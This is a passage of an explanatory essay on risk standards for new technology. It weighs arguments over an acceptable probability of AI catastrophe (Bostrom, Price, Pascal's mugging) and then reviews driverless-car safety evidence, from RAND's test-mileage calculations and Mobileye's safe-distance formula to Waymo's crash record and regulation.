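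Another participant pointed out that Bostrom lets the probability of disaster stand for the share of people who die. His simplest calculation therefore treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97 percent of people die so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would find the second option monstrous, yet for anyone who cares about the future of humanity it is better than the first, because it leaves survivors. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, and that the lottery produces much more unequal results. These are good reasons to distinguish the cases, but his calculation doesn't include them, so anyone who accepts them has agreed that life expectancy isn't enough to settle the question.

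Critics also proposed other ways to save people who are dying now, such as research on ageing or preserving brains in the hope that doctors can revive them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a longer wait, but noted that research on ageing has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for preservation. Others worried about outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. If a failure would be as bad as 1,400 years of good life would be good, the highest risk Bostrom considers acceptable falls from 97 to 49 percent.

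### A low bar for taking danger seriously

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to the harm that AI was already doing. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Price's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Price thinks a danger to 8 billion people requires a much stricter standard. As a very crude upper limit, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation,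 about 1 in 10 million flights.

Price therefore puts the heavier burden of proof on people who want to dismiss the danger. Wrongly dismissing it could kill everyone, which is far worse than worrying about it needlessly. Experts who call the danger fanciful should ask how likely they are to be mistaken. Ord and colleagues ask the same of anyone who reports a tiny risk.

An obvious objection is that anyone could then block any technology by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed mugger promises an enormous reward in exchange for a wallet. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to only 0.008 expected deaths, but an opponent of the technology can always imagine something worse. Price concedes that applying the principle requires experts who can tell serious warnings from invented ones. He adds that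 the objection hardly matters for AI, because leading researchers put the danger far above one in a trillion.

Price makes a strong case that society should investigate the danger, since the effort is small compared with the possible loss. His limit of 1 in 10 million for taking the risk is harder to defend, because he doesn't count what people would lose while waiting to reach it. If the risk started at 50 percent and declined at 10 percent a year, reaching the limit would take about 154 years. Under the timing rule, waiting that long would be worthwhile only if the background risk were below 1 in 100 million a year.

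### What would settle the dispute

The timing rule can represent both sides, because they disagree about what to count as $m$. Someone who cares only about people alive today sets $m$ to their death rate, 2.5 percent a year. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives sets it to the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, which might be 0.1 percent. The table gives the best delay for each, assuming the risk from AI starts at 50 percent.

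| Time for the AI risk to halve | Best delay for people alive today | Best delay for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 700 years | None | None |
| 70 years | None | 170 years |
| 7 years | 9 years | 39 years |
| 8 months | 3 years | 6 years |

If safety research makes almost no progress, waiting helps nobody. If it progresses very fast, both sides want a delay of a few years. They disagree most when the risk declines slowly but steadily, because a long delay then makes humanity much safer, but most people alive today die before the launch.

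Better evidence about the pace of safety research could therefore narrow the dispute without changing anyone's moral views. Researchers could check whether known kinds of dangerous behaviour become rarer as successive models become more capable. This evidence would be imperfect, because the fatal failure might be of a kind nobody has seen. The pace also depends on what people do during a delay. A moratorium that also halted safety research would not reduce risk, and one that let a careless developer take the lead could increase it.

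No experiment can show whether future people count, but we can give their interests partial weight. In the case where the risk halves every seven years, launching after nine years gives a person alive today a 64 percent chance of reaching the new era and humanity a 79 percent chance. Launching after 39 years changes those chances to 37 percent and 95 percent. If people would give up a tenth of their own chance for the sake of future generations, as one participant in the online discussion proposed for life expectancy, they could wait about 19 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would fall from 20 percent to 7 percent.

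## Driverless cars: the standards applied to one technology

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Delaying driverless cars that drive better than people would let some of those deaths continue, and releasing ones that drive worse would add to them. In 2016 and 2017, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, calculated how much test driving it would take to determine whether a car drives better or worse than people, and how many people might die because of a delay. Driverless taxis have since covered hundreds of millions of miles, so we can compare the forecasts with the cars' record.

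### How many miles would be enough?

In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their rate was no higher. The 3/n rule gives the answer:

$$n = \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275\ \text{million miles}.$$

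A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Even cars twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22 percent chance of passing the test by driving that far without a death.

A death makes the test longer. Let $m$ be the number of deaths expected over the test distance at the human rate. The probability of seeing no more than one is then $e^{-m}(1+m)$. This falls to 5 percent when $m$ is about 4.74, so testers who have seen one death need about 435 million miles. If they have seen two, the condition is

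$$e^{-m}\left(1+m+\frac{m^2}{2}\right) = 0.05,$$

which gives $m \approx 6.30$, or about 580 million miles.

Cars that are only slightly safer than people need far more. If the human death rate is $\lambda_0$ and the cars' true rate is $\lambda$, a test with 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement requires

$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_0-\lambda}\right)^2.$$

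| True improvement on human drivers | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 11 billion | 518 years |
| 10 percent | 51 billion | 2,300 years |
| 5 percent | 215 billion | Nearly 10,000 years |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety before release by test driving alone, at least for deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a 20 percent reduction in injuries would take only 161 million miles to detect. Kalra and Paddock recommended adding simulations, staged scenarios and pilot schemes.

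Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, objected that this makes the problem look harder than it is. A car much better than people at avoiding ordinary crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones too, so testers can learn a lot from injuries. By its count, 5.4 million miles without an injury crash would match the human record. It also pointed out that Kalra and Paddock had counted deaths rather than fatal crashes, though correcting this lengthens the test slightly, to 291 million miles.

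A fall in injuries is persuasive evidence of a fall in deaths when the improvement is large. Suppose driverless cars cause 80 percent fewer injuries than human drivers do. They would cause as many deaths only if their ratio of deaths to injuries were five times as high. This could conceivably happen, for instance if the software drove gently in town but failed to recognise a lorry lying across a fast road. But if the cars caused only 10 percent fewer injuries, a slightly higher ratio would be enough to cause as many deaths.

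Driverless Future also objected to treating the failure rate as constant, because a developer can fix a fault in every car at once or ground the whole fleet. Most products lack this advantage. But the ability to update every car at once also weakens the evidence from past miles, since a software update can introduce a fault as quickly as it can fix one.

### Ten percent better or ninety

In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared two policies for driverless cars. One lets people buy the cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and the other delays sales until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. The researchers ran 500 scenarios that varied how quickly people adopted the cars, how quickly the cars improved and how much people drove. Over the long term, waiting did not save lives in any scenario. It made little difference in some, and in the worst case it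 led to more than half a million additional deaths.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes one pair of scenarios.

| | Release at 10 percent safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Years until the cars drive 80 percent of all miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the first scenario, the cars become about 90 percent safer than human drivers by 2035 because they learn from the miles they drive. Nearly all of the benefit depends on this assumption. Cars that were 10 percent safer and drove 1 percent of American miles would prevent only about 37 of 37,000 deaths a year. Early release saves hundreds of thousands of lives only if it makes the cars improve sooner and helps them spread.

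By the 2016 study's calculations, verifying the 10 percent improvement would have taken 51 billion miles, so nobody could have done it before release. Cars that were really 90 percent safer would be much easier to recognise as better than human drivers. One death or none in 435 million miles would be enough to show it, and such cars would have a 92 percent chance of meeting that standard. Confirming that they were at least 90 percent safer would still take at least 2.75 billion miles without a death. RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

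A regulator who applied the 10 percent rule might therefore approve cars that were 10 percent worse than human drivers. If those cars drove 1 percent of all miles, they would cause about 37 extra deaths a year, and at 80 percent, about 3,000. The study provides a good argument for starting early on a small scale and watching the results, but much less support for selling the cars to everybody before anyone knows whether they are safer than human drivers.

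### Koopman's objections

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long criticised the idea that companies should release driverless cars early so that they can learn. One of his objections, from 2018, is that learning may be much slower than advocates of early release expect because there are so many different surprises on the road.

Two driverless cars could both start out meeting a dangerous surprise once in 10,000 miles, yet gain very different amounts of safety from testing. If the first car faces 100 possible surprises, each turning up once in a million miles, its developers will have seen more than 99 percent of them after five million miles. If the second faces a million possible surprises, each turning up once in 10 billion miles, its developers will have fixed about 10,000 of them after 100 million miles, and the car will be only 1 percent safer. Developers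 can reduce this problem if one fix covers many similar surprises, but they have to show that it does.

Koopman also objects to using the average death rate as the only test. The average can fall even as the risk rises for pedestrians, who never chose to take part. A driver who runs a red light and hits somebody is negligent, however safely they drove before. Koopman thinks the company behind a computer driver should be held to the same duty of care, even if its cars are safer on average.

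These objections show that a company can't justify present risks just by predicting future benefits, especially when it imposes the risks on people who have not agreed to them, though they don't show that delay saves lives. Kalra was also cautious about releasing cars as soon as they were slightly better than average. She told RAND that the right moment probably lay between that point and near-perfection, because a backlash after a crash could halt the industry.

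### Proofs about driving

In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed replacing some of this testing with proof. Their rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, define terms such as a safe following distance, a reckless lane change and a proper response to danger. A car that obeys the rules will never cause a crash, by the rules' own definition of cause, and if every road user obeyed them there would be no crashes.

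The safe following distance allows for the worst case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a time $\rho$ to respond, may still be accelerating during that time, and then brakes only moderately. The gap must be at least

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B},$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $a$ is the rear car's greatest acceleration, $b$ is the least braking it will apply and $B$ is the front car's hardest braking. The first two terms are how far the rear car travels before it responds, and the third is how far it travels while braking. The last is the front car's stopping distance.

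If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), with $\rho$ = 0.5 seconds, $a$ = 2, $b$ = 4 and $B$ = 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is about 40 metres. If a wet patch reduces the rear car's braking from 4 to 3, the safe distance rises to 59 metres. Koopman and two colleagues, one of them from Mobileye's parent company Intel, pointed out in 2019 that a car can't apply the formula safely without knowing the road's grip and slope. Someone also has to choose how cautious to make the assumptions. If the car leaves a very long gap, other drivers will keep moving into it.

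The formula also assumes that the car locates other vehicles correctly, but its cameras and neural networks can make mistakes. To reduce this risk, Mobileye builds two separate perception systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and laser sensors. As with redundant software, the benefit depends on the two systems failing independently, and heavy rain could impair both at once.

Sayan Mitra and colleagues at the University of Illinois found a way to use proof on a car that relied on a neural network they couldn't verify. The network found the car's lane from camera images. They proved that the steering program would keep the car in its lane as long as the errors in the network's estimates stayed within limits they had calculated. They then measured how often the errors stayed within those limits in different lighting and on different road surfaces. They could not prove that the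 errors always would, but they had turned the vague question of whether the car could see well enough into one that testers could measure.

The researcher David Manheim proposed in 2024 to combine such results into an argument that a whole car is safe. The argument would start with a verified operating-system kernel, add measured failure rates for the sensors, and then use driving rules like Mobileye's to prove that the car would not cause a crash. Manheim calls this provable safety "modulo assumptions", meaning that the proof holds only if its assumptions are true. His proposal is an answer to critics who say that proof is useless outside a computer. But most of the danger may lie in the assumptions about perception and other people's behaviour, which still have to be tested on the road.

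### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas, according to Waymo's safety data. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same places, they had 95 percent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and 82 percent fewer that caused any reported injury. They also had 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86 percent fewer involving cyclists.

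The 95 percent figure is based on few crashes. The published numbers imply that Waymo's cars had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent. In Atlanta the figure is 100 percent, but human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over the same distance, so Waymo might have had none by luck. The injury figure is much more reliable, because it compares about 180 Waymo crashes with the more than 1,000 expected of human drivers.

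How much safer Waymo's taxis appear depends on the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo calculates that rate from police records in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the busier districts where its taxis drive most, because human drivers crash more often there. About 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82.

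Waymo's cars have hardly driven in snow, and the figures combine many versions of the software. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it shows that the cars improve on present traffic, but not that they drive as well as a careful person.

### The insurance institute's count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a separate comparison made for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Driverless-car companies had to report even trivial bumps to the government, while human drivers often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read each incident's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They judged that only 22 percent of 736 crashes might have met that standard.

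Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68 percent lower than the rate for human drivers, which was 4.06. The judgement about each crash was subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against the cars.

In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3 percent higher than the human one, but it was based on only two crashes. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same short distance. With so few crashes, the result is compatible with a rate anywhere from 87 percent lower than the human one to nearly four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

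The two comparisons agree closely on injuries overall, but not city by city.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's data: its cars and human drivers | IIHS data: Waymo's cars and human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All areas | 0.67 and 3.77 (82 percent lower) | 0.28 and 1.49 (81 percent lower) |
| San Francisco | 0.67 and 6.71 (90 percent lower) | 0.31 and 1.27 (76 percent lower) |
| Phoenix | 0.56 and 1.95 (71 percent lower) | 0.25 and 1.33 (81 percent lower) |
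| Los Angeles | 0.86 and 2.49 (65 percent lower) | 0.39 and 1.73 (77 percent lower) |

Waymo's estimate of the injury rate for human drivers in San Francisco is more than five times the institute's, partly because Waymo adds unreported crashes. Much of the remaining difference probably arises because the institute used the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the districts it serves. Waymo's choice seems fairer for judging its taxis, but outsiders need to check a benchmark that a company chooses for itself. The best reason to believe the result is that the cars do much better than human drivers under both methods.

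Teoh and colleagues also found that nearly half of the Waymos in these crashes were empty. Empty cars lower the injury rate even if the driving is no safer, because they have no occupants to injure. This can't explain the 68 percent reduction, however, because that figure includes crashes without injuries.

The types of crash suggest how much driving rules could achieve. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars from behind 40 percent less often than they ran into human-driven cars, but that difference could be due to chance. A car that always keeps Mobileye's safe distance can't make the driver behind it do the same. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 of the more serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that many involved serious mistakes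 by other drivers.

### Three deaths

News reports describe at least three fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in one of the others, NBC Bay Area reported. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another driver then ran over the motorcyclist and fled, according to Boing Boing (2025). In Dallas in August 2026, a man died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

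A fair comparison has to include these cases, even though the Waymo did not start the collision in any of them, because the human figures also include drivers who were not to blame. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is about twice the rate Kalra and Paddock used, partly because Teoh and colleagues count a two-car crash once for each driver. Their rate is the better benchmark here because Waymo also counts every crash involving one of its cars.

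At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo had only the two reported by June 2026, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 6 percent chance of having two or fewer. To bring that chance down to the usual standard of 5 percent, Waymo would need to drive about 286 million miles with two fatal crashes, or 352 million with three. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to test deaths separately. It had been adding about 50 million miles a quarter, so it could soon reach the necessary distance, unless more fatal crashes occur.

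### What crash rates leave out

In the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, which is illegal. Austin's school district listed 19 cases, according to The Robot Report. Waymo announced a voluntary recall in December 2025 to correct the software, but the violations continued. In January 2026, a car requested help from a remote worker, received the wrong answer and passed a school bus whose stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, at least one driven by a person.

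None of this appears in the crash rate unless a car hits somebody. The crash rate also leaves out an incident reported by The Verge Today (2026), in which a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. In the school-bus cases, real use exposed the problem without an injury, which is what advocates of learning by deployment hope for. But several attempted fixes failed, even though the rule was simple and Waymo knew exactly what was wrong.

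### What the law requires

American federal law has traditionally let manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and regulators order recalls if they later find a defect. The federal government has not required driverless cars to pass a test of driving ability before they go on the road. Since 2021, the national road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes, under an order it revised in 2025 (Espeland, 2026, *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*). States add their own rules. California, for example, requires separate permits for testing cars without a driver and for offering them to the public.

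Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles designed to make automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is higher than the human average, which includes drunk and reckless drivers. The government planned to have the full approval system running in 2027. Regulators will have to estimate how often careful drivers crash, but ordinary statistics don't separate their miles from everyone else's.

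A 2022 EU regulation calls for makers of fully automated vehicles to provide evidence from audits, simulations, track tests and road tests. Its indicative target is no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. At 25 miles per hour, that is one death per 250 million miles, well under half the American rate in 2013. Under the 3/n rule, a company would have to drive 750 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate. It can't do that before release, so the regulator has to rely on an argument that combines other evidence, much like a safety case.

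### How the forecasts turned out

Kalra and Paddock were right that developers would release driverless cars without first proving their safety in terms of deaths. Waymo came close to the 275 million miles in their simplest calculation only after six years of carrying passengers. They were also right that injuries would be easier to measure than deaths. Driverless Future's claim that different kinds of crash would decline together has also held up, at least for crashes causing minor and serious injuries.

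In 2020 the IIHS forecast that driverless cars might prevent only about a third of crashes if they drove too much like people, because many crashes come from decisions such as speeding rather than failures to see. Claims Journal's *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study's Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* (2020) reported an industry group's reply that they could avoid about 72 percent. The institute's own result of 68 percent is much closer to the industry's figure. The comparison is imperfect because both forecasts concerned crashes that people now cause, while human drivers also run into Waymo's cars. The institute's low forecast also applied only if the cars drove too much like people, and Waymo programs its cars to obey speed limits.

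The choice that Kalra and Groves described, about cars 10 percent safer than people, never arose in quite that form. Waymo ran its own taxis in a few places rather than selling cars, and by the time they had driven 7.1 million miles without a driver, its researchers reported 55 percent fewer crashes than human drivers. Kalra and Groves's central assumption, that cars improve through use, is still hard to confirm. In the institute's data, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but that could be chance. An earlier study had found 64 percent fewer crashes in 2017, when the cars still had people ready to take over. Waymo has since removed those people and moved into harder traffic, so its cars may have improved even if their crash rate has stayed steady.

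Kalra's warning about a backlash proved correct. Uber eventually gave up its programme after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and General Motors' Cruise stopped driverless operation in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

Waymo bases its decisions to release new software on a safety case and uses the crash record to check those decisions afterwards. Some of its early evidence came from simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo's public description of its safety case mentions methods, measurements and test results, but no proof. Cost-benefit reasoning has had more influence. Waymo still cites RAND's argument against waiting for perfect cars, though its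 own injury figures now support that argument better than RAND's model, which started from a 10 percent improvement in safety.

That evidence applies only to Waymo. The institute's researchers also examined crashes involving Cruise, Zoox and other companies, but could not calculate their crash rates because those companies published too little information about how far their cars had driven.
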